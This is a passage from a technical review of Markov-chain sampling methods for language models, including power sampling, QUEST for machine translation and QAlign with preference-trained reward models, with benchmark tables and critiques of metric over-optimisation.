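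- After any prefix, the proposal gives each possible ending at least e^(−η) times its probability under the uniform distribution.
- The entropy jump has the same positive value at every branch node and is zero everywhere else.
- The subtrees below a branch node all have the same shape.

The last condition implies that all paths have the same number of decisions, k, at the same depths. Let b be the depth of the first one. The number of steps needed to come within a distance δ of the target is then

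- at most about e^(2η) · k · log(1/δ) with cuts at entropy jumps,
- at least a constant times T/b with uniform cuts, if b is no more than T/2 and δ is less than 1/2.

The proof of the upper bound resembles the worst-case bound for the tilted target. Entropy-based cuts fall on each decision with probability 1/k. A cut at the first decision redraws all the decisions, and no importance weight exceeds e^(2η) because the target and the proposals are both close to uniform, so every step has at least a 1/(k · e^(2η)) chance of producing an exact draw from the target. The lower bound holds because a uniform cut reaches the first decision with probability b/T, and the first decision cannot change until that happens.

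In one example, a text of 1,000 tokens has five decisions, the first at depth 10 with two options, and perfect symmetry. Entropy-based cuts bring the chain within 0.01 of its target in at most 21 steps, while uniform cuts need at least 389. This advantage disappears if the first decision comes late. With ten decisions and the first one halfway through the text, half of uniform cuts redraw all ten decisions, compared with a tenth of entropy-based cuts.

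The symmetry conditions also make the problem easier than it usually is. The proof uses only the cuts that redraw every decision, so a chain that starts over at every step would have an even better bound of e^(2η) · log(1/δ) steps, without the factor k. The theorem supports revisiting early decisions if a sampler keeps prefixes, but it doesn't show why a sampler should keep them. Keeping prefixes helps when good texts are rare and the chain can find their parts one after another, but the symmetry conditions exclude such problems.

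### Accuracy with entropy-based cuts

Zhou and colleagues tested five models on MATH500, HumanEval, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the 2026 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, first with uniform cuts and then with entropy-based cuts.

| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 |
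|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.4 → 71.9 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 29.4 → 30.2 | 8.2 → 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.1 → 79.0 | 59.8 → 59.9 | 32.4 → 34.1 | 9.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 79.5 → 80.2 | 75.8 → 79.3 | 38.8 → 40.0 | 9.5 → 10.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 49.1 → 49.7 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 31.8 → 32.8 | 2.9 → 3.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.7 → 68.8 | 67.9 → 68.4 | 32.0 → 33.3 | 8.0 → 8.7 |

Accuracy is higher in all 20 comparisons, but the median gain is just 0.9 points. Of the six comparisons that Zhou and colleagues tested for statistical significance, only Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 and Qwen3-8B-Base on HumanEval showed significant gains. In the runs for these tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did slightly worse on HumanEval with entropy-based cuts (58.7% versus 60.3%). Better cuts probably help, but usually much less than one might hope from the theorem.

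### Power sampling on harder problems

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested Karan and Du's original method in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, with γ = 4 and ten steps per block. The method raised accuracy on MATH500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models. This is far less than the 25 points Karan and Du reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, probably in large part because Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared the method with sampling at a token temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution.

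There was no consistent gain on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The table also includes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

| Model and year | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

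Each year has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Power sampling clearly beat ordinary sampling in only one row, and greedy decoding did about as well there with a single pass. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored 6 to 14 points higher than power sampling.

Power sampling also produced more broken answers. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The target distribution may be partly responsible, because once a model starts repeating itself, each further repetition becomes highly probable, and raising probabilities to the fourth power favors repetition even more. If so, a sampler that reached the power distribution faster would not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found a result consistent with this when they limited the cuts to positions where another model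 predicted that reinforcement learning would change the base model's choices. Accuracy stayed at about 10%.

Zhou and colleagues measured gains on AIME, but these do not settle the matter. They used problems from a different year than the other study, and only one of their models, Qwen3-8B-Base, was also in that study's AIME tests. They checked two of their AIME results for significance, and neither was significantly better than sampling at a low token temperature.

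### Entropy-based cuts with an external score

The lower bound for uniform cuts still applies in full when a quality estimator or a reward model supplies the score. It depends only on the fact that a cut after the first decision cannot change that decision, which is true for any score and any β.

The upper bound holds for an external score only if the target it produces still satisfies the symmetry conditions. The proof doesn't depend on the score being a log-likelihood, but it requires all texts to be almost equally probable, and an external score is meant to make some texts more probable than others. If the best text has e¹⁰ times the weight of the worst, η is at least 5, and the bound grows by a factor of at least 22,000.

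The method itself needs only a small change. With proposals from the unmodified base model, the acceptance probability for the tilted target becomes

α = min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · S/S′}

But computing S requires the model's full next-token distribution at every position, so the base model can no longer be a black box. It is also unclear whether high entropy marks the right places to rewrite in a translation. A translation model often splits probability between synonyms, which raises the entropy but makes little difference to quality. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues cover only the power distribution, so the gains in the table may not carry over to other target distributions.

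### A yes-or-no score

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* compares different cuts for a score with only two values, depending on whether a text follows a given grammar, such as that of a database test script. Valid texts have weight 1 and invalid ones weight 0, so the tilted target is the base model's distribution restricted to valid texts, and β plays no role.

Ordinary proposals would be almost useless here. Out of 500 drafts of a test script by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only two were valid. The sampler therefore blocks tokens that the grammar forbids, as grammar-constrained decoding does, and uses the chain to correct the resulting distortion. Let V(y) be the product, over all positions, of the share of probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. The constrained decoder writes y with probability p(y|x)/V(y). If every proposal is a completely new text, the acceptance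 probability is therefore

α = min{1, V(y′)/V(y)}

If the tokens that the grammar allowed at one step together had only 1% of the model's probability, V contains a factor of 0.01. The chain therefore favours texts for which the grammar excluded little of that probability.

The paper compares three ways of choosing where to cut the text: uniformly, more often where the model is uncertain, and always at the start. On 36 small tasks, ten steps reduced the estimated divergence from the target by average factors of 2.1, 2.4 and 5.1 respectively, relative to constrained decoding alone. These factors are only rough, because the estimate differs from the true divergence by an unknown constant. Starting over converged fastest, although it keeps nothing from the previous text and writes about twice as many tokens per step as uniform cuts. This fits the analysis of the reasoning tree, where starting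 over also does better if the proposals are already close to the target.

The chain that converged fastest did not produce the most useful texts. The researchers gave 100 database scripts from each method to a program that searches for software bugs by running many variations of its starting inputs. Starting from the scripts of the chain that cut at uncertain positions, the program reached 33.7% of the branches in the database's code within an hour, compared with 28.3% for scripts from constrained decoding alone. Among the three chains, the closer a chain came to the target, the less code its scripts covered, although the differences were small. The researchers suggest that cutting at uncertain positions produces more variants of the same script, which may suit this kind of testing better than samples faithful to the target.

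## Tests in machine translation

Faria and colleagues designed QUEST for translation, and in their 2024 experiments they compared it with ordinary ancestral sampling. The source texts came from the 2023 test sets of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Tower-7B and ALMA-7B, two 7-billion-parameter models built on the open model Llama 2, each translated between English and German and between English and Russian, in both directions, for a total of eight settings.

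Each method produced 128 translations of every source text. QUEST used the pure Gibbs target with scores from CometKiwi-XL, a larger 2023 version of CometKiwi. It ran with seven values of β between 0.01 and 1. Ordinary sampling has no β, so Faria and colleagues varied its token temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1.

A separate metric, XCOMET-XL, measured quality. Unlike CometKiwi-XL, it compares each translation with a human reference. Diversity was one minus the average BLEU score between pairs of translations of the same text, where BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. Raising the token temperature makes translations more varied but worse, so neither number is enough to compare methods. Each method instead gives a curve of quality against diversity, and the better method has higher quality at the same diversity.

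The formulas for both measures treat the 128 translations as a set, so a repeated text counts only once. If the evaluation code does the same, a chain that spends 100 steps at one translation is not penalised for the repetition. Ordinary sampling at a low temperature would benefit in the same way, so it is hard to tell which method this favours.

### Results

QUEST had the better trade-off in six of the eight settings. It raised XCOMET-XL scores by up to 2 points out of 100 for Russian, in both directions and with both models. The advantage was more noticeable when translating from English than into it. Ordinary sampling gave better quality from German to English, so these are presumably the other two settings.

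CometKiwi-XL, the metric that guided the chain, scored QUEST's translations higher in every setting, including German to English, where the judge did not. This looks like over-optimisation, in which the estimator's score rises without true quality improving.

Faria and colleagues later added English to Chinese, English to Czech, and both directions between English and Icelandic, a language with far less training text. They used only ALMA-7B because Tower's training data included some of the test sets. QUEST had the better trade-off in all four directions. The Icelandic results need some caution because Tan and colleagues saw neural metric scores rise on English–Icelandic while overlap with the reference translations fell.

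Faria and colleagues also tested whether the chain reaches translations that a larger pool would miss. For English to Russian with ALMA-7B, they drew 512 fresh samples per source and counted how many of each method's 128 translations also appeared among them. QUEST's translations had no overlap with the pool more often than ordinary samples did. The comparison with ordinary samples is needed because two independent sets of samples from such a spread-out distribution also share few texts. The result shows that QUEST visits less likely translations, but not that the best of them is better than the best of the 512.

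### The missing control

In the six hours that QUEST needed for 2,000 source texts, ordinary sampling could have drawn 768 translations per source instead of 128. One could then use some extra computation to score these with CometKiwi-XL and keep the best 128.

The QUEST paper does not compare its method with reranking a pool of samples by the estimator's scores. Its baseline does not use the estimator, so the experiments measure the combined effect of using an estimator and running a Markov chain. Reranking might have achieved much of the same gain. Faria and Smith note that QUEST had not been tested as a way to select a single good response.

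Some of the computation is probably unnecessary, because sentences differ in how much they gain from search. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found that the base model's average uncertainty about the next token predicts moderately well how much a sentence gains from reranking, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 across four models. It barely predicts how many candidates the sentence needs, with correlations of 0.00 to 0.08. If chains behave similarly, a translation system could skip the search for sentences with little to gain, but it couldn't choose the right number of steps in advance.

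### A summarisation test with a known score

The toy experiment with GPT-2 has no estimator error, because the score depends only on the summary's length. The score is the height, at that length, of a bell curve with mean 7.5 and standard deviation 3.75, limited to the range 0.01 to 0.99 and then converted to log-odds. It falls from about −2.1 for summaries of 7 or 8 tokens to −4.6 for those of 16 or more.

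Faria and colleagues compared QUEST with ordinary sampling and with a "truncated Gibbs" method, which takes a batch of ordinary samples and redraws from it, favouring high scores. QUEST came closer to the reference distribution than either.

This is reasonable evidence that the chain moves toward high scores, and no flaw in a learned scorer can explain the result. It is weaker evidence that the chain reaches the pure target. The truncated method redraws base-model samples in proportion to exp(r/β), which approximates the tilted target instead, and it may have done worse partly for that reason. Faria and colleagues also do not explain how they computed the reference distribution.

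### The pure and the tilted target compared

On English–Russian data with Tower-7B, translations sampled from the two targets scored similarly on both XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL. Those from the pure target were slightly more diverse on average.

One would expect a small difference in this direction, because the pure target removes the base model's preference for common wordings. But the sampling temperature may also explain it. If the proposals were sampled at a token temperature of 0.8, as in the main experiments, the short acceptance rule meant that the tilted target used a sharpened base model, which would reduce diversity by itself. Faria and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. It covers only one model and one language pair, so it gives no strong reason to prefer either target for translation.

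### A judge from the same family

Faria and colleagues report no human ratings. They argue that the gains on XCOMET-XL are more realistic because that metric played no part in the sampling. But XCOMET-XL and the metric used for sampling both belong to the COMET family, so they may make related mistakes, which weakens the argument.

Pombal and colleagues tested how far this problem extends. They had Tower-v2-7B produce 20 candidates for each English sentence to be translated into Chinese, and selected one by *minimum Bayes risk*, which picks the candidate that a metric rates as most similar, on average, to the others. Here are the results with COMET-22 as that metric, compared with greedy decoding:

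| Metric | Greedy decoding | Selection with COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 87.2 | 88.4 |
| XCOMET-XL, with reference | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| CometKiwi | 81.2 | 82.0 |
| BLEURT | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| BLEU | 44.5 | 40.2 |

The related metrics rose along with COMET-22, while the overlap-based BLEU fell by more than four points. BLEU is also an imperfect measure, because it penalises good translations with unusual wording, but human ratings also cast doubt on the gains. Pombal and colleagues report that a Tower-v2 system that used COMET in this way at WMT in 2024 came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human raters.

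The same effect may have inflated QUEST's gains. Faria and colleagues note that their CometKiwi-XL gains always exceed 2.7 points, a difference that earlier research found to reliably indicate real improvement. Pombal and colleagues warn against reading metric differences this way when the metric has influenced the translations. The 2-point gain on XCOMET-XL is better evidence, but it is unknown how much of that gain a human reader would notice.

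In August 2025, the conference organisers Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic rankings might favour systems that rerank with quality estimators or minimum Bayes risk. In November, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human raters placed Shy-hunyuan-MT considerably below the top systems, although it had led the automatic rankings in all but one language pair.

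Statistical correction has so far helped only a little. Pombal and colleagues trained a model to use several other metrics to predict the score COMET would have given without the interference. In the main version, agreement with human rankings of systems rose from 0.8277 to 0.8278 overall, and from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest systems. A variant that used only reference-based metrics and learned from more systems reached 0.866 overall. A few hundred human ratings of QUEST's output would be more informative than these adjustments.

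### Long passages

Faria and colleagues grouped English–German translations by source length and found that the XCOMET-XL scores of QUEST's samples fell as the sources got longer. On the longer sources, QUEST scored lower than ordinary sampling. They suggest that length also explains the poor German-to-English results, since that test set contains short passages as well as single sentences.

They offer two explanations: the chain may need more steps for long texts, or the estimator may be unreliable on them because its training data contained few. They favour the second, which fits the results better. A slow chain keeps the same opening for most of its run, so it produces similar translations of ordinary quality, which would put it below low-temperature sampling on the trade-off curve. If that were the cause, CometKiwi-XL should also have scored ordinary sampling higher, but it scored QUEST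 higher at every length.

Later research supports the suspicion about estimators. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, joined consecutive error-free segments into longer and longer passages. CometKiwi's score dropped by 1.5 to 5.6 points out of 100, depending on the language, as the passages grew from one segment to five, although every passage was equally good.

A uniform drop of this kind does little harm to a chain, which only compares translations of the same source. A preference for shorter translations of that source is more serious, because the chain would drift toward them. The same researchers collected pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professional annotators judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric should choose the shorter one half the time. For QUEST's four directions, the shares were:

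| Direction | CometKiwi | XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 41.8% | 48.4% |
| English to Russian | 53.8% | 57.5% |
| German to English | 60.4% | 68.1% |
| Russian to English | 60.7% | 56.2% |

Each figure is based on 80 to 91 pairs, so differences of a few points may be chance. Still, the scorer and the judge both tend to give higher scores to shorter translations into English. If QUEST's chain exploited this bias, the judge, XCOMET-XL, would have scored its translations higher. The bias therefore can't explain why QUEST lost on German to English, but it may have inflated its result on Russian to English.

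The most worrying result for QUEST is that CometKiwi-XL, the estimator it used, barely agreed with human rankings in one test. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) compared metric rankings with human ones on about 200 paragraphs each for English to Russian and English to Chinese, with eight translations per paragraph from different systems. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, CometKiwi-XL's rank correlation with humans was 4.9 for Russian and 1.6 for Chinese. The translation it scored highest was the one humans rated best in about 16% of cases, against 12.5% for a random pick.

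English to Russian is one of the directions where QUEST gained most. The two results can both be right, because strong systems in 2025 produced translations of similar quality, while samples from a 7-billion-parameter model vary much more and are easier to rank. Noise in the human ratings is not the main reason for CometKiwi-XL's failure, since language models that compared the translations in pairs did far better on the same data, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reaching correlations of about 31 for Russian. With a stronger base model and paragraph-length text, a chain guided by CometKiwi-XL might well follow nearly random preferences.

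### Numbers, dates and names

Faria and colleagues acknowledge that estimators sometimes miss wrong numbers and names. Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, measured how often the original CometKiwi misses such errors. Two translation experts took correct Greek translations of English sentences and introduced one error into each, producing 1,850 pairs. CometKiwi scored the correct version higher in 94.5% of pairs, but its performance depended heavily on the type of error.

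The size of the score difference also affects a chain. The last column below converts the average difference into relative weight under the pure target, using the log-odds scale with β = 0.1 and assuming that the correct translation scores 0.85.

| Type of error | Correct version preferred | Average score difference | Weight of correct version relative to wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date or time | 72% | 0.003 | 1.2 |
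| Tense or aspect | 83% | 0.011 | 2.3 |
| Number | 89% | 0.015 | 3.1 |
| Name | 99% | 0.113 | about 1,100 |

A chain with these weights would remove nearly all wrong names but hardly any wrong dates. In the 28% of date pairs where CometKiwi did not prefer the correct version, the chain would make the error more frequent. At β = 1, even a wrong name only halves a translation's weight.

The high figure for names probably overstates how well estimators handle them. The experts replaced one name with a different one, a blatant error, whereas real systems more often choose the wrong established form of the right name. In *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), three translation approaches had similar COMET scores, but the Gemini model rendered names more accurately than the others. Estimators can also miss inconsistencies across sentences. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*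 (2026) used texts about a single person or thing and found that models with high scores from a reference-free COMET metric often translated them as if they described several, for instance by switching between masculine and feminine nouns.

QUEST accepts any score, so a user can add checks to the estimator. Faria and colleagues suggest giving a very low score to translations that fail a check, though they did not test this. For example, a simple program could compare the digits in the source and the translation, so that the chain would rarely stay at a text with a wrong year.

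### Later work on translation

No independent group appears to have published a replication of QUEST's translation results. The main follow-up, QAlign, covers other tasks. Other researchers cite QUEST but use different methods for the same goal. Wu, Lei and Monz train the model so that its likelihood tracks quality, and *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) builds quality estimation into decoding.

The most similar recent system is the one that Wu, Troshin and colleagues entered at WMT in 2026. It prompts a language model for a translation, then prompts it seven times to improve on the previous version. Each new version depends only on the source and the version before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain over complete translations. However, the chain has no acceptance rule, and the way the model tends to revise determines which translations it reaches. A judge model then compares all eight versions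 in pairs and picks the one with the most wins.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini, revising translations in sequence and then reranking them with CometKiwi-XL beat reranking independent samples, although the evaluation again used neural metrics, COMET and MetricX. Using this procedure to sample from a Gibbs target would require the probability of each revision and of its reverse, as in the whole-sentence rewriting of Forristal and colleagues. It would also require a numerical score for each translation, which pairwise comparisons do not directly provide.

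## Using reward models learned from preferences

In translation, the chain's scores come from estimators trained on human ratings. Chat responses rarely have ratings, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. QAlign replaces the quality estimator with such a reward model and leaves the chain unchanged.

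### Fitting scores to comparisons

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in which a person compared two language models' answers to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking for recent changes, and the person preferred its answer. The comparison doesn't show whether the person preferred it for the name, the length or the advice.

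The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 turns many such comparisons into scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred to another with the same score, a 73% chance if its score is one point higher, and an 88% chance if its score is two points higher. The odds that the first response is preferred are exp(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, so odds multiply across comparisons. If people prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by three to one, the model predicts that they prefer A to C by nine to one. Real preferences can also form a cycle, where most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores fits them.

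Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that maximise the average of log P(preferred beats rejected | x) over all the pairs. Each training step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the rejected response winning. This probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.02 when the preferred response scores four points higher, so training mostly adjusts the scores of pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly.

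The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number instead of a probability for every token. The layer computes a weighted sum of the network's internal summary of the prompt and response, which has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Training only this layer would be logistic regression on the difference between the summaries for the two responses being compared, but in practice training changes the whole network.

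### What comparisons leave open

The model's predictions depend only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding the same number to all of a prompt's scores leaves the predictions unchanged. That number can vary from prompt to prompt, so a response that scores 3 on one question can be worse than a response that scores −2 on another.

This makes no difference to the chain, which only compares responses to the same prompt, so the added number cancels in the acceptance rule.

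If every response to a hard prompt is bad, the chain favours the least bad ones, and their scores don't show that they are bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) describes this problem for best-of-n and adds an "outside option" to the comparisons, which lets the reward model learn what counts as good enough. The method draws candidates in small batches and can stop early. One configuration cut reliability failures by 70%, and another made generation over 22% faster on a film-review task. A chain could use the same threshold to decide whether to return a response.

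In principle, the comparisons determine the scale of the scores. If people prefer one response 73% of the time, its score must be about one point higher, and doubling all the scores would wrongly predict 88%. The scale then measures how consistently people agree, which isn't the same as how much better a response is. For example, almost everyone may prefer a response with one fewer typo, which would give it a much higher score.

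When the reward model is well fitted and β = 1, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses under the tilted target is their ratio under the base model times the odds that people prefer the first to the second. Setting β to 0.5 squares those odds.

The scale loses this meaning if the same kind of response wins every comparison. Doubling the scores then always improves the fit, so they keep growing until training stops. QAlign's reward model for mathematics is close to this case, because Faria and Smith's released code labels correct solutions as preferred and incorrect ones as rejected. The size of its scores depends partly on how long training lasted, and a β that suits one reward model may be far too large or too small for another.

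### Calibrating β

Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain would accept about half of its proposals. They tuned it on 128 samples from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, which gave β = 1 for their mathematical reward model and β = 0.5 for a general one.

If the base model's scores are normally distributed and each proposal is an entirely new draft, an acceptance rate of about 50% corresponds to s = σ/β = 1, where σ is again the standard deviation of those scores. QAlign usually keeps part of the response, which makes proposals more likely to be accepted, so its s is probably larger. If every part of a response contributed independently and equally to the variance of its score, a 50% acceptance rate would correspond to an s of about 1.5.

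Actual scores are not quite normally distributed. Faria and Smith found that, for individual prompts, the scores of the base model's responses form two clusters, each roughly a bell curve. They suspect that this happens because reward models are trained to separate preferred responses from rejected ones. When there are two clusters, β also determines how much probability each one gets. Suppose that 30% of responses belong to the upper cluster, which is two points above the lower one and equally wide. Under the tilted target, its share rises to 76% at β = 1 and to 96% at β = 0.5.

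A rate of 50% shows that the chain keeps moving, but not that the target contains good answers. The most accurate β may be quite different. Faria and Smith also used the β from GSM8K for all their other tests with the general reward model, including those unrelated to mathematics.

### One prompt at a time

Preference training aims at the same tilted target, but with one set of weights for all prompts. One method, *direct preference optimisation* or DPO, does this without a separate reward model. It starts from a rearrangement of the tilted target's formula:

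r(x, y) = β log(h(y|x)/p(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is exactly the kind of constant that comparisons leave open. It cancels when this expression replaces the scores in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [log(h(y₁|x)/p(y₁|x)) − log(h(y₂|x)/p(y₂|x))]))

DPO replaces h with the language model it is training and fits that model directly to the comparisons. With perfect fitting and the same β, DPO and a long enough QAlign chain would produce the same distribution. In practice, the model trained with DPO is a compromise between prompts. The QAlign chain avoids this compromise, and a user can change the reward model from one prompt to the next.

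QAlign's chain requires computation at every prompt. In the QAlign experiments, preference training of the DPO model used 271,000 comparisons and about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. A chain of 1,024 steps with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, at two operations per parameter and token and the 500 tokens per step that the QAlign code assumes. The training run therefore used about as much computation as running the chain on 2,100 prompts. A popular chat service would receive more prompts than that almost immediately. The chain makes more sense for a few valuable prompts, or for a commercial model that its users can't train.

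### From a chain to one answer

A user usually wants one response, but the chain produces a long sequence of them. The last response is at best a random draw from the target distribution, so QAlign uses the whole sequence to decide on a response.

For questions with a short final answer, it takes a majority vote. Each step counts as one vote for the answer in its current text, regardless of the reasoning. The vote converges to the answer with the highest total probability under the target. A long vote is almost always right if the correct answer has 55% of the probability, even though a single draw would be wrong 45% of the time. But if the correct answer has 40% and one wrong answer has 45%, a long vote is almost always wrong. The most probable answer is less arbitrary than the most probable text because its probability is summed over many different solutions.

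An essay or a letter has no final answer to count, so QAlign applies minimum Bayes risk to the texts in the chain:

ŷ = the y in the chain that maximises Σₜ u(y, yₜ)

where yₜ is the text at step t and u measures the similarity of two texts. Majority voting is the special case in which u is 1 if two responses have the same final answer and 0 otherwise. For open-ended responses, Faria and Smith used ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two texts share.

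Neighbouring texts in a chain often share most of their reasoning, because a cut near the end keeps everything before it. A vote over 1,024 steps therefore includes fewer than 1,024 independent answers.

### Weighted majority voting

The same decision is possible without a chain. *Weighted majority voting* draws independent responses from the base model and gives each one a vote of size exp(r/β):

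share of answer a = Σ exp(rᵢ/β) over responses with answer a / Σ exp(rᵢ/β) over all responses

This is *importance sampling*, which estimates averages under one distribution using samples from another. Each sample's vote is proportional to its importance weight, and dividing by the total vote cancels the unknown factor Z. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote converges to its probability under the tilted target, as in QAlign. Minimum Bayes risk also has a weighted version, in which each similarity counts in proportion to exp(r/β).

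One GSM8K problem concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. Suppose that the base model writes five solutions and β is 1:

| Answer | Score | Size of vote |
|---|---|---|
| $26 | −1 | 0.37 |
| $26 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $26 | −1 | 0.37 |
| $18 | 1 | 2.72 |
| $18 | 0.5 | 1.65 |

An ordinary vote picks $26, the answer one gets by forgetting the baking. In the weighted vote, $18 wins with 72%.

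Unequal weights waste some of the samples. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each vote. It is five when the five votes have equal weight and one when a single vote has all the weight. In the example it is 3.3, so the weighted vote is about as reliable as an unweighted vote over 3.3 independent draws from the target.

The reward model does not have to be very good to change the result. If the base model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer gets more total weight once its average weight is more than a third larger. At β = 1, this happens if the reward model scores every correct solution 0.29 points higher than the solutions with that wrong answer.

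### Mathematics with a purpose-built reward model

In the first QAlign experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems from GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. GSM-Symbolic contains variants of GSM8K problems, for instance with different numbers, to test whether models depend on familiar wording.

The reward model started from the same Llama model and learned from 64 pairs of solutions per training problem. The released code also adds the dataset's own solution to the correct ones. If the model got a problem right every time, the code creates wrong solutions by replacing the correct answer with a random number. This number is never larger than the correct one and is occasionally equal to it, so a few "wrong" solutions are right. The reward model might also learn from these pairs that larger numbers are better, though it is unclear how many such pairs the training data contained.

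Every method produced 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, QAlign's error rate kept falling as the chain ran longer, while ordinary majority voting stopped improving early. Best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a while, but its error rate eventually rose. Weighted voting did well at first but became relatively worse after about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations, roughly the compute needed to process 58,000 tokens.

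On GSM-Symbolic, best-of-n and weighted voting degraded more than ordinary voting, which doesn't use the reward model. QAlign matched ordinary voting once it had enough computation. Faria and Smith take this as evidence that QAlign's chain is robust to a flawed reward model. The flaws did little harm, but QAlign also gained nothing over ordinary voting by using the reward model.

### Five benchmarks with a general reward model

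In their second, more realistic experiment, Faria and Smith used the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released the training data and checkpoints from several stages of training. The base model was Tülu3-8B-SFT, which was trained to follow instructions but had no preference training. The reward model, Tülu3-8B-RM, was trained on the same preference data as Tülu3-8B-DPO, the preference-trained model in the comparison.

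The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500 (competition problems), TruthfulQA (misleading questions), MMLU-Redux (general knowledge), and IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions such as a minimum length. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 1,024 samples per question.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
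| Weighted voting | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Voting, base model | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Voting, DPO model | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |

On all five benchmarks, QAlign beat every other method that used the same base model. Faria and Smith's abstract also presents QAlign as better than DPO across the five benchmarks, which is true only of the average. The DPO model was ahead by 0.1 points on GSM8K, 0.2 on MMLU-Redux and 0.8 on IFEval. QAlign was ahead by 2.2 points (11 problems) on MATH500 and 6.1 on TruthfulQA. Without TruthfulQA, the averages are 70.9 for QAlign and 70.7 for DPO.

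A tie is still a good result for a method that never changes the model's weights. QAlign also needs only about half as many tokens for the same number of samples, but it can't generate the samples in parallel. The experiment didn't include a chain that starts from the DPO model, which someone with access to both would probably want to try.

Best-of-n did very badly, particularly on MATH500, where it scored more than 21 points below weighted voting with the same reward model. Best-of-n does not always trail weighted voting, however. In *Compare to Correct* (2026), it scored 48.5% on MATH and weighted voting scored 47.4%. That comparison used a small mathematical language model and a reward model much better suited to the task, since it judges each step of a solution.

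Weighted voting beat ordinary voting on three of the five benchmarks, but its average is lower because of its 49.5 on IFEval. Without IFEval, it would lead by an average of 61.6 to 59.7.

### The gap on IFEval

That result is hard to explain. Weighted voting and QAlign estimate the same decision, yet QAlign scored 75.4 on IFEval, almost 26 points more.

With normally distributed scores, weighting leaves an effective share of exp(−s²) of the samples. At s = 1 this is e⁻¹, or 37%.

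| s = σ/β | Effective share | Effective number out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 377 |
| 1.5 | 11% | 108 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 19 |
| 3 | 0.01% | a few responses dominate |

The acceptance rate of 50% implies an s between about 1 and 1.5, so weighted voting should have had the equivalent of at least a hundred draws from the target. Ordinary voting stopped improving early in these experiments, so a hundred votes should be nearly as good as a thousand. The gaps of about 5 points on MATH500 and TruthfulQA are therefore unexpected.

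A bad reward model cannot fully explain the difference between the two methods. If the target favours responses that ignore the instructions, it should lead both methods to produce them. Something else must affect one method more than the other.

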